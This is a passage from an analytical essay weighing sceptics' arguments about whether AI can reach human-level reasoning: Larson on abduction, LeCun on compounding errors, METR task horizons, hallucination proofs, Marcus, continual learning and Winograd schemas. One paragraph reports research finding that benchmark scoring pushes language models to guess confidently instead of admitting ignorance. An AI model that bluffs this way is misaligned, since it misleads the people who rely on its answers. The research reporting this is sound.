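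The claim that combining deduction and induction doesn't help is less obvious. Deduction only derives what the premises imply, so it can't introduce a burst main that nobody has mentioned. Simple induction can establish that the street is wet on 40% of mornings, but not why. Combining the two adds no step that would introduce the water main. This argument is persuasive for induction that counts things a programmer has listed in advance, but much of the later dispute depends on whether it also holds for a network that forms its own internal concepts.

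Larson makes a related objection to I. J. Good's self-improving machine. He argues that designing a better mind is an open-ended problem that requires guessing what might work, so a machine that could do it would already be capable of abduction, and Good simply assumed such a machine. The objection is fair but limited, because Good claimed only what would follow if such a machine existed, and today's forecasters start from AI that writes code and expect it to acquire research taste. Larson would expect progress to stall there, since research taste is largely abduction in his terms.

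### Choosing among endless explanations

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who reviewed the book at length for Mind Matters, thought the deepest difficulty was relevance, and wrote that "we have no clue how to program relevance". Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences* gives his example of documents missing from a bank's safe deposit box. A corrupt official or a greedy relative may have taken them, they may have burst into flames, the owner may have hidden them and then lost his memory, or aliens may have been involved. People consider the official but never think of the local zoo keeper.

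He supported this with the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem from mathematical logic, which he took to mean that any consistent set of data has infinitely many explanations. This stretches the theorem, which concerns the sizes of the mathematical structures that satisfy a set of statements. Such a structure doesn't explain anything in the way a thieving official explains an empty box. But his basic point doesn't depend on the theorem, because anyone can go on inventing explanations for the empty box, and new evidence that rules some out will suggest others.

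Which facts are relevant also changes from moment to moment. The New Atlantis reviewer has a coffee mug beside his laptop and knows endless facts about it, such as that it can hold batteries and played no part in the French Revolution. When a gust of wind lifts his papers, the only relevant fact is that the mug is heavy enough to hold them down.

AI researchers encountered a version of this difficulty in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem. If a programmer gives a logical program a rule that painting a block changes its colour, the program can't infer from that rule that the block stays where it was. The programmer has to state that too. With 50 possible actions and 200 properties, a programmer could need close to 10,000 statements about what does not change. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to manage with roughly one statement per property, or about 200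 in this example.

Philosophers had meanwhile given the name to the broader question of how a thinker knows which of its beliefs a new event affects without checking them all. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its battery from a room with a bomb in it. Its engineers teach it to ignore irrelevant consequences, but the bomb goes off while it is listing the thousands of consequences it has decided to ignore. Jerry Fodor tied this question to abduction. He argued that how good an explanation is can depend on anything else a person believes, whereas the computations that cognitive scientists had in mind work on a few symbols at a time.

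Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began attacking AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, thought it was a mistake to look for rules at all. Decades before Larson, he complained that rules need further rules, and he thought this regress had no end. He believed people escape it because their bodies, needs and habits make some aspects of a situation matter to them before they begin to reason. He also mocked the idea that early successes showed AI was on its way, using his brother Stuart's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon.

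Larson's conclusion about narrow tasks has the same form and the same weakness. Climbing trees doesn't lead to the moon because no tree can cross the known gap to it. The comparison works only if someone shows independently that a similar gap separates current methods from general intelligence. Dreyfus's regress shows one for hand-written rules but, as he accepted, it doesn't apply to neural networks, which don't rely on rules about when to use their rules. By 1992 he worried that networks would generalise in ways people find bizarre unless they shared the human sense of which things are alike.

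### Attempts to program abduction

From the 1970s, INTERNIST-1, a medical program developed in Pittsburgh, searched for diseases that would account for a patient's symptoms. One of its designers described the work as mechanising abduction. The claim that nobody knows how to program human reasoning is therefore too strong if it means that nobody has built a program that reasons from effects to causes.

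Abductive logic programming, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s and 1990s, defined the task precisely. The programmer supplies a set of rules, a list of permitted assumptions and a set of constraints that must hold. Given an observation, the program looks for assumptions that imply it when combined with the rules and that don't violate any constraint. For the wet street, the rules might say that rain, a cleaning lorry or a burst main each make the street wet, and that rain also makes the roofs wet. If the roofs are dry, assuming rain leads to a contradiction, so the program returns the lorry and the burst main as possible explanations.

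One obstacle was computing time. Thirty permitted assumptions can be combined in over a billion ways. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in 1995 that, for ordinary propositional logic, just determining whether an explanation exists belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists think is harder than the travelling salesman problem. The other obstacle was that the programmer had to list the permitted assumptions in advance. If a street was wet because a film crew had hosed it down for a shot, the program couldn't find that explanation unless the programmer had included film crews in the list.

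Bayesian inference replaces yes-or-no answers with probabilities. It multiplies how likely each hypothesis was beforehand by how strongly it predicts the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Here is the wet street with invented but reasonable numbers, assuming that dry roofs have a 2% chance after rain and a 98% chance otherwise:

| Hypothesis | Probability beforehand | Chance it would wet the street | After seeing the wet street | After also seeing dry roofs |
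|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20% | 95% | 81% | 8% |
| Cleaning lorry | 5% | 90% | 19% | 90% |
| Burst main | 0.1% | 90% | 0.4% | 2% |

The method adjusts probabilities in the direction a sensible person would, and it calculates by how much. But the film crew has a probability of zero in every column. Adding a row for "something else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can say how likely "something else" is to wet a street without specifying what it is.

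Both approaches can therefore choose between hypotheses but can't supply them, which is the same gap Frankfurt found in Peirce's schema. Language models have changed this, since a model trained on text about film crews can suggest a film crew as a hypothesis. Researchers now combine language models with the older approaches. Batzoglou (2026) asks whether language models can propose exceptions to a set of general rules when observations contradict it.

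### Whether anyone needs a theory

Larson's premise that nobody has a theory of abduction matters only if engineers need one. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that they usually don't. In computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers had tried to build in what they knew about how people do the task. This helped for a while, but methods that used search or learning with much more computing power overtook that approach. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should build only general methods that can discover this complexity.

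Language models learn to judge relevance without anyone programming them to do it. A model asked about the empty deposit box will suggest the bank official before the zoo keeper, because people who write about missing valuables do. It picks up this skill as a by-product of learning to predict what millions of people, who could already judge relevance, would write next.

Natural selection is an even older precedent. Larson accepted in FARSIGHT that it produced general intelligence, and it did so without a theory of anything. He can answer that evolution tested whole animals in the real world for hundreds of millions of years, so its success is little evidence that training on text will work. That is true, but it is an argument about which training process will work, and it has little to do with the lack of a theory.

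The bitter lesson has limits. It is an induction from a handful of cases, and in all of them a computer could check whether it had succeeded, for example by winning a game or getting a word right. Many everyday abductions can also be checked, because somebody eventually finds the burst pipe or the bug in the program. The New Atlantis reviewer criticizes Larson's focus on abduction on the grounds that it usually has a definite goal that one could imagine training an algorithm to reach. Leaps like Copernicus's are harder to train for, because there are few examples to learn from and it took generations to find out that he was right. So one would expect training to match the abduction of a decent mechanic or doctor well before that of Copernicus.

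Sutton disagrees with the developers of language models about how his lesson applies to them. He told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he considered these models a dead end because they learn from what people have written and not from the consequences of their own actions.

### What the word "inductive" describes

Larson says that machine learning is only induction. This is true of training, but it doesn't follow that the trained network can only perform induction when someone uses it. A child learns long division partly from worked examples, then uses deduction to solve a new problem.

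In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that induction can produce a procedure that isn't a table of frequencies. They trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using only some of the possible pairs. When they examined the network's computations, they found that it represented numbers as angles and combined them with trigonometric identities. This method also works for pairs left out of the training data.

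Addition is very different from Dupin's reasoning. The Debrief reports on a study of something closer to human thought, in which researchers compared people with a tuned version of Gemma-7B, a language model, as both learned new concepts from examples. The model's scores rose and dipped at many of the same points as people's, and the researchers suggest that it may be using a similar procedure. The similarity is only suggestive, since different procedures can produce the same mistakes. Even if the procedures are similar, learning a concept from examples is induction.

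The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-authors (2025) argue that the resemblance is misleading. On their account, a language model's explanations look abductive because it learned from texts in which people had already reasoned that way, and the model has no grasp of whether its explanation is true. They are surely right about where the ability came from, but that doesn't by itself show that the ability isn't real, because people also learn how to explain things largely from other people. If the model's explanations of new cases turn out right as often as a competent person's, only people who judge reasoning by its process will still have an objection.

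Dembski changed his mind on roughly these grounds. He had thought inference to the best explanation "forever beyond the reach of artificial intelligence". In Mind Matters' *Inferring the Best Explanation Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he describes giving a puzzle to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4. A pianist playing in a bar suddenly has to stop. The pianist's best friend puts a gun to his head, and the pianist thanks him and plays on, while the crowd isn't bothered. ChatGPT suggested a rare condition that makes the pianist freeze until a fright releases him. When Dembski offered the word "hiccups", it immediately identified the gun as a folk cure and explained why this fitted better. Google's Bard failed to solve the puzzle, and even with the hint, its answer questioned why the friend thought a gun would help.

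This is only one story, and the model had probably read something very like it, since a well-known riddle about a barman, a gun and a customer with hiccups has the same solution. The model also needed the hint, but its unaided guess was in the right area, and it had no list of answers to choose from. Dembski added a colleague's suggestion that the program might be weighing a huge number of stored hypotheses, much as a chess program examines millions of positions, and he thought people deserve more credit for managing with fewer. That may be so, but it replaces the claim that machines cannot do this with the claim that they do it differently, which is no obstacle to superintelligence. Researchers have since begun to test abduction more systematically. *Abductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found human-like biases in the models' abduction, while Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann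 (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, still called abduction poorly understood.

### From "no known method" to "not soon"

Even if Larson is right that general intelligence needs a breakthrough, it may not be far off, because the timing of breakthroughs is hard to predict. Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict a future discovery in detail without making it in the process. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day of reading the report. By contrast, physicists have been waiting for controlled fusion since the 1950s.

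The odds of reaching human-level reasoning by a given year depend on how often breakthroughs come and how many are missing. If they arrive at random, once every 30 years on average, and one is missing, the chance of it arriving within five years is about 15%. If two are missing and the second can only follow the first, the chance of getting both is about 1%. If breakthroughs come once every ten years on average, those chances rise to about 39% and 9%. Larson doesn't say how often breakthroughs come or how many are missing. His argument is a good reason not to treat superintelligence by a given year as inevitable, but it isn't enough to judge whether 2030 or 2130 is more likely.

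### Reviews of the book

Reviewers in 2021 mostly found the core argument convincing but criticized other parts of the book. Viraj Kulkarni, writing in The Wire Science, called the case about abduction cogent but pointed out that Larson never defines intelligence and assumes the human kind is the only one. He also thought Larson dismissed opponents such as Turing and Stuart Russell too quickly. The missing definition weakens the argument, because if a machine could be generally intelligent without reasoning as people do, the claim that human reasoning depends on abduction would settle much less.

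In *Ghosts in the machine*, Broad (2021) accepted Larson's account of the methods but thought he neglected the data. Larson discusses how Google Translate turned the "pen" in "the box is in the pen" into a writing instrument, because that is the more common meaning. Broad noted that the same reliance on frequency causes "she is a doctor" to be translated with a male pronoun, and that Larson says almost nothing about this error.

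Much of the warmest support came from Mind Matters, a site run by the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design as an alternative to evolutionary theory. The site describes human exceptionalism as an enduring truth. Larson is a fellow of the institute, and Dembski is a leading figure in the intelligent design movement. These ties don't make the argument wrong, and Dembski himself publicly retracted part of it. But articles on the site sometimes make stronger claims than Larson does. *No AI Overlords?* says that some of the necessary thought processes "are just not computations, period", whereas Larson thinks machine intelligence is possible. The same article repeats Dembski's statement that machines do no better than chance on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. But AI systems had passed 90% on them by 2019, according to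 Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023).

### Larson since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a year and a half after the book came out. Larson first responded by narrowing his claim. Mind Matters' *Mythic AI is Dangerous* (2023) quotes him calling language models impressive but confined to the web, unable to drive a car or act in the natural world. He now described general intelligence in future AI as an open question.

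By September 2025, Larson no longer thought "narrow" was the right word, and he adopted the term "Wide AI" for systems that can talk about almost anything, placing them between narrow AI and AGI (Larson, 2025). In the next part of the article, he wrote that their breadth is "a trick of scale, not a step toward general intelligence". This position is awkward for him because he had argued in his book that machine learning was "perpetually stuck on narrowly defined applications", and his evidence was that a chess program couldn't play Go. Once a single system can translate, write code and discuss missing documents, he can no longer rely on that evidence and needs a new argument that breadth isn't progress toward general intelligence.

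Larson made his largest concession in 2026, when he wrote in *After AI* that Anthropic's model had "impressively" answered the hard language questions he had offered in the book as notorious challenges for AI. He called the change in AI's capabilities a "quantum jump", and it came in his own field, language processing. He is part of a class action against Anthropic over its use of the book. If the model was trained on the book, its success is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the training data included the questions and his discussion of them. Larson doesn't dismiss the success on those grounds, and he describes a general advance.

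Larson is disappointed by how it happened. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, lets a model process all the words in a passage together instead of one after another. Larson calls this a tweak and says the rest was computing power and a vast amount of human writing. "We didn't learn anything interesting about ourselves," he writes, and he thinks cognitive science has gained nothing.

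He may well be right about that, but it weakens his old argument more than the forecasters'. In 2021 he held that understanding language requires abduction, and that abduction would require a major scientific breakthrough. Machines then answered the questions he had chosen himself, after only a tweak and a lot of computing power. Either those questions never required abduction, and he misjudged what does, or a machine acquired enough abduction to answer them without anyone having a theory of it.

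Larson (2026) argues in *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now* that language models have no connection to the world. He asks how the word "cup" comes to refer to the cup on his kitchen table, and answers that nobody knows. Philosophers call this the grounding problem. He argues that a language model learns how descriptions of falling relate to other descriptions, but not what makes something a fall. He also says that AI has not solved causation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to reason about causes with diagrams of what affects what, but somebody has to name the variables first, which is the same problem as in the film crew example.

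One strength of the new argument is that it leads to a prediction. Larson expects models to do worse when a physical situation is slightly unfamiliar, such as when an object is oddly balanced or a container has an unusual opening. He also cites self-driving cars as evidence, saying they "don't yet 'work'". That claim is hard to accept without qualification, because Waymo has sold rides in driverless cars since 2020, though only in areas it has chosen and mapped.

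Larson still thinks current AI is induction. His next book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, written with the investor Chee-We Ng and due in January, argues for AI that supports human judgement. Penguin Random House's page for the book describes today's models as relying on "statistical induction at scale". Larson contrasts them with infants, who learn about objects, containers and causes by handling things, from a tiny fraction of the data. Current training is extremely wasteful by comparison. But a wasteful method can still reach human-level reasoning if a company can pay for enough data and computing power, so the comparison counts against the forecasts only if something other than cost prevents this.

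## Arguments from the design of language models

Some critics argue that the way developers build language models limits what those models can ever do. Because most of these arguments name a particular mechanism, they are easier to test than those of Larson, who starts from human reasoning and doubts that machines can do it.

### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. His best-known objection is to autoregressive models, which write one token at a time. He set it out in posts reproduced on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. If each token has the same probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, whatever came before, and the model can never get back, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*.

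With an error rate *e* of 1% per step, the model succeeds 37% of the time over 100 steps and 0.004% of the time over 1,000. LeCun accepts that training can make *e* smaller but thinks "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". To complete 1,000 steps half the time, a model needs an *e* of about 0.07%, and a tenth of that for a task ten times as long.

The algebra is correct. The open question, according to a post on a Stanford website, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), is whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview that Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

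LeCun's formula doesn't allow for models correcting their errors, but reasoning models do sometimes write that an earlier line was wrong and redo it. Even a modest ability to recover keeps the chance of being on track from falling toward zero. If a model goes wrong at 1% of steps, but has a 10% chance per step of noticing and fixing the error once it is off track, its chance of being on track settles at about 91%, however long it keeps going.

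An outside check can help even if the model never detects its own mistakes. If the 1,000 steps are divided into ten blocks of 100, with a reliable test after each block and a repeat of any block that fails, each block takes 2.7 attempts on average and the whole job takes about 2,700 steps. Without the tests, the model would need around 23,000 attempts at the full 1,000 steps, on average, to succeed once. Coding agents work roughly like this when they have good tests to run, but no such test exists for a business plan.

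Retrying also helps less if a system fails the same task every time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data which found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Many failures are therefore due to the system's inability to do the task rather than chance, and a second attempt won't help.

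There is some direct evidence that models have become better at recovering from mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a review of failed runs, that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. The newer models still struggled where feedback was unclear.

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun repeated the argument in September 2025. He was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

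### Testing for a constant failure rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of the compounding argument that researchers can compare with data. He suggested that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task would square the agent's chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

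This model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon, the length of task in skilled-human working time that it completes with 80% success, should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

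Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant failure rate much worse. Using its original task suite, METR estimated the model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes and its 50% horizon at 289 minutes. With a constant failure rate, 80% success at 27 minutes would imply only 9% success at 289 minutes. The model's success rate therefore falls far more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict.

In February 2026, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis with a more flexible curve had convinced him that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. That would weaken LeCun's argument, since it suggests that agents do not accumulate damaging errors as they work.

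But the mismatch doesn't establish this, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never recovers from a mistake and fails at a constant rate throughout each task, but the rate depends on the kind of task. Its half-life is 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Overall, its success rate is 80% on 27-minute tasks and 50% on 289-minute tasks, the same as Opus 4.5's. Nearly all its successes at 289 minutes are on the easier kind of task.

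Zhao proved that this works for any success curve of the shape METR fits, as long as the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. The same curve is also compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task. Repeated runs of the same task carry more information, and Zhao used them to look for falling failure rates but found no clear sign of one in any model. For five leading models, including Opus 4.5, the older METR data suggest a rising rate, but only under assumptions that can't be checked against the data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Longer tasks may also be harder per minute, which would look like a rising failure rate.

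The ratio of 0.09 rules out a single failure rate for all tasks but doesn't settle whether agents recover from their errors. The continued fall in the failure rate matters more for the forecasts. METR found in 2025 that the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled about every seven months, and Ord pointed out that a failure rate that halves every seven months would produce exactly this result. LeCun's formula could be right for every model ever built without limiting how long a task future models can complete, unless something stops *e* from shrinking, and he hasn't shown what would.

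### LeCun's alternative

LeCun wants to build machines around a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the machine's own actions. In his design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), one part converts the visible portion of a video into a list of numbers that describes the scene in abstract terms. Another part predicts the corresponding list for the portion that is hidden or still to come. Training reduces the distance between the predicted list and the one computed from the real footage.

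Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde* explains that generative models try to reconstruct details, while JEPA keeps only the essentials. JEPA could predict where a passing car will be in two seconds without predicting how every leaf on the trees behind it will move. The machine would decide how to act by testing possible actions in its world model and choosing the sequence with the best predicted result.

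Errors can also compound when a planner uses a world model. If it looks 100 steps ahead, it feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors can grow. It can limit this growth by observing the real world after each action and planning again. But a language model agent can do something similar when it runs a program, reads the error message and changes its approach.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the project "starts with fundamental research" and won't quickly produce a product. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that early results in preprints from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's training target but showed that current models remained brittle. For now, world models are a plausible way to improve robots, but they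 give much weaker support to the claim that language models have reached their limit.

### Proofs that some errors are inevitable

Researchers call a language model's confident false statements hallucinations, and several have proved that developers can't eliminate them entirely. The proofs hold under the definitions they use, but those definitions are unusual.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, count any disagreement between a model and the correct answer as a hallucination. They assume that both the model and the rule that determines correct answers are computable, meaning some program could calculate them. They then use a diagonal argument, in which they list every possible model and question and construct a rule whose answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, whose answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, so that every model on the list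 is wrong about at least one question. Since no model can learn every computable rule, a model used as a general problem solver must sometimes hallucinate.

This argument relies only on language models being computable, so it also applies to people if human reasoning is computable. It doesn't show that errors will be common or that they will affect questions a user would ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the impossibility result but argues that good enough training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. Both claims can be true because a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions that hardly ever come up.

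The proof also implies that a model can't remove all its hallucinations by reasoning for longer. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a reason to add outside help, such as document search or a human reviewer. Search can reduce errors, but a model combined with a search program is still a program, so the diagonal argument applies to the combination too.

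Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the objectives used to train language models lead to errors even when the training data contain none. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. A model that can't tell them apart reliably will also sometimes write false ones. Birthdays are an example, because no pattern lets a model work out one person's birthday from another's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model trained only to predict text will get roughly 20% or more of them wrong.

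This assumes that the model's probabilities match the data reasonably well and that it answers instead of admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after later training because of how developers score them. A benchmark that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. Developers can change this by deducting points for wrong answers. With a three-point deduction, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure.

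These definitions can be far from everyday usage. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a "fact" is any statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if that statement is a correct proof of an unsolved theorem.

People also make errors, and hospitals and software companies get reliable work from them by using second opinions, tests and review. An AI that sometimes makes errors could therefore still work at human level. But the kind of error matters as well as the rate, because a law firm that has procedures for catching a mistyped page number may have none for catching a realistic but invented court case.

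### Whether a machine can learn human behaviour from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a stronger mathematical claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. She has to find a program, within some size limit, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and she doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

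Van Rooij and colleagues present a proof, the "Ingenia Theorem", that learning human-like behavior from data is intractable. As situations become more complex, the resources needed grow so quickly that no real computer could supply them. The proof is by contradiction. A fast learning method could also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which an earlier proof had shown to be intractable. That problem is to tell whether a small program could predict a source of data perfectly or no small program could predict it better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they call today's systems "decoys".

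Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof does not match the claim, which is about learning from human behaviour. The proof requires a method that can learn from any data source a computer can sample quickly, even one scrambled beyond recognition by a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is much more orderly. A record of people's chess moves, for example, has to reflect the rules of chess.

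He points out that the same proof would show that a machine can't learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, which neural networks have been doing since 2012, or even to tell dark images from bright ones. He argues only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved that learning human behaviour is infeasible, and doesn't claim to have proved that it is feasible.

Guerzhoy responds to a possible repair of the proof, the argument that people can carry out any algorithm, including one that scrambles data. Guerzhoy replies that people's working memory is limited, so they often need pen and paper for this, and that the learning problem may become easier if the data include the steps they write down. Developers of reasoning models rely on written steps for much the same reason.

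The theorem's low bar also makes it hard to apply to current systems. Language models predict what people will write next far better than chance, which would be surprising under the theorem if human writing were one of the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that success in simple situations won't carry over to complex ones, but then they need evidence about where performance stops improving, which the theorem doesn't provide. The theorem also concerns imitation of people, while a developer using reinforcement learning can reward a working program or a valid proof whether or not a person would have produced it.

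Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a different impossibility argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They hold that no model can capture systems as complex as human beings. This argument faces a similar difficulty, since a machine might do people's work as well as they do without being a model of people.

### Marcus and symbolic reasoning

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was criticising neural networks long before large language models existed. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even numbers, which all end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it put a 0 at the end of those too. A person who saw the same examples would usually conclude that the output is always the same as the input.

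Marcus concluded from this that reasoning depends on rules with variables, such as "for any *x*, return *x*", which apply even to things the reasoner has never encountered. Neural networks learn associations that can fail outside the range of their training examples. So he thinks AI needs to combine networks with symbolic systems, which manipulate explicit rules and facts. Researchers call this combination neurosymbolic AI.

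The best reply is that the failure came from the particular design of his network, which had separate connections for each digit, so training on the others couldn't teach it anything about the last one. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, which makes a general copying rule much easier to learn. The network that learned to add remainders also shows that training can produce a procedure that works on new examples. But large models working without tools can still get mechanical tasks wrong, such as multiplying two very long numbers.

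A model with tools can get the exact answer by writing a line of code to do the multiplication. The interpreter that runs the code is symbolic in Marcus's sense, since it applies the same rules to any digits. Marcus argued in 2025 that the success of models with code interpreters had vindicated neurosymbolic AI. He has a point, since developers got reliable arithmetic by connecting a network to a symbolic system. Proof checkers play a similar role in mathematics.

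This concession costs the forecasters very little, because current methods already include tools. If language models needed symbolic ones, they now have them.

A code interpreter answers only part of Marcus's complaint. It runs a program as written, but the network still has to produce the right program. If the program is based on a misreading of a tax rule, the interpreter will calculate the wrong tax. Marcus also wanted systems with explicit knowledge of the world that people could inspect, which an interpreter doesn't provide.

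### Learning on the job

Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters once they release it. Within a conversation, the model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, but it loses what it picked up from that text once the text is gone. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* lists this lack of lasting memory among LeCun's objections.

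In a 2025 essay, Patel illustrated the problem of continual learning by imagining a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after the first mistake and gives the next student written notes on what went wrong. No set of notes would be good enough for a beginner to play well at the first attempt. Human employees are often not very useful in their first week either, but they improve by practising and seeing what happens. *Agent economics*, a forum post, argues that AGI-level agents will need a breakthrough in continual learning, which some people expect to take 5 to 20 years.

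Developers can't simply keep training a model while people use it. Psychologists showed in 1989 that teaching a neural network new material can erase what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Later methods reduce this forgetting, but a company would also have to check every updated model for new faults and might need a separate version for each customer.

In current systems, a surrounding program lets the model save notes as files and load the relevant ones when it starts again. This works well for facts, such as which supplier a client distrusts or which fix has already failed. It also works for skills the model can turn into code, since a script that produced last month's accounts will produce this month's. It works less well for an editor's sense of when a paragraph is dull, which neither people nor models can fully write down.

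Memory files don't make the network itself learn, and they may or may not be good enough in practice. One test would be to give a system the same job for three months and see whether it improves as much as a new employee would. Most benchmarks can't measure this kind of improvement because every task starts from scratch.

Developers also train new models every few months, and can include what they learned from the old ones. People learn faster than this, but it may be enough for automating AI research, because the company training the model already has the code, the experiments and the records of what failed. It would help less with the work of a hospital that keeps its records private. The lack of continual learning is therefore a stronger objection to TED-AI by 2027 than to SAR.

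## Reasoning tests designed to expose the limits of AI

Sceptics have often supported their arguments with tests that people find easy but sceptics expected machines to fail. Language models have since passed most of the older tests, so the debate is now about what passing them shows.

### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with pairs of sentences like this one:

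- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Most readers don't notice any ambiguity because they know how things fit into containers. Levesque named these pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar example. Larson used them in his book as a test of common sense.

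A program gets one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to work out what the pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains how this format defeats simple tricks. A program that always picks the nearest noun is right about only one sentence in each pair, so it will average 50%, no better than guessing. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that word associations would solve. For example, they ruled out a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

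No program did much better than chance in a 2016 competition on Winograd schemas. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score, 57.1%, to 2018. By November 2019, a language model had reached 90.1%.

One way to get an answer from a language model is to replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and check which sentence the model assigns the higher probability to. Researchers improved the scores by training models further on similar sentences, including about 44,000 written by crowd workers. Memorised answers can't explain all the success, because in June 2019 a model scored 89.0% on a version of the test that used sentences the designers had never released.

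Kocijan and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the test had failed to measure common sense. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop it. They had assumed that a program would need to know about sizes and containers to solve the trophy sentences, because people use that knowledge. But a model might pick the right noun by learning patterns in language and still be unable to use facts about sizes and containers to pack a box or follow a video of someone packing one. The test also covered only a small part of common sense. For example, only one schema involved reasoning about what other people know or believe.

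Some researchers had raised this objection long before any machine passed. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Davis by email that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for the schemas without getting any closer to understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could probably crack the test, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

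The early failures still showed that the programs of 2016 lacked human common sense, since a program that had it would have passed. But the designers were wrong to assume that a program could pass only if it had common sense.

They suggested harder replacements, such as reading a long document and answering questions about it in free form, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now routinely do both, though free-form answers are much harder to grade than a program's choice of noun. Larson has since accepted that a model can answer the hard language questions in his book.

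### Tests of abduction

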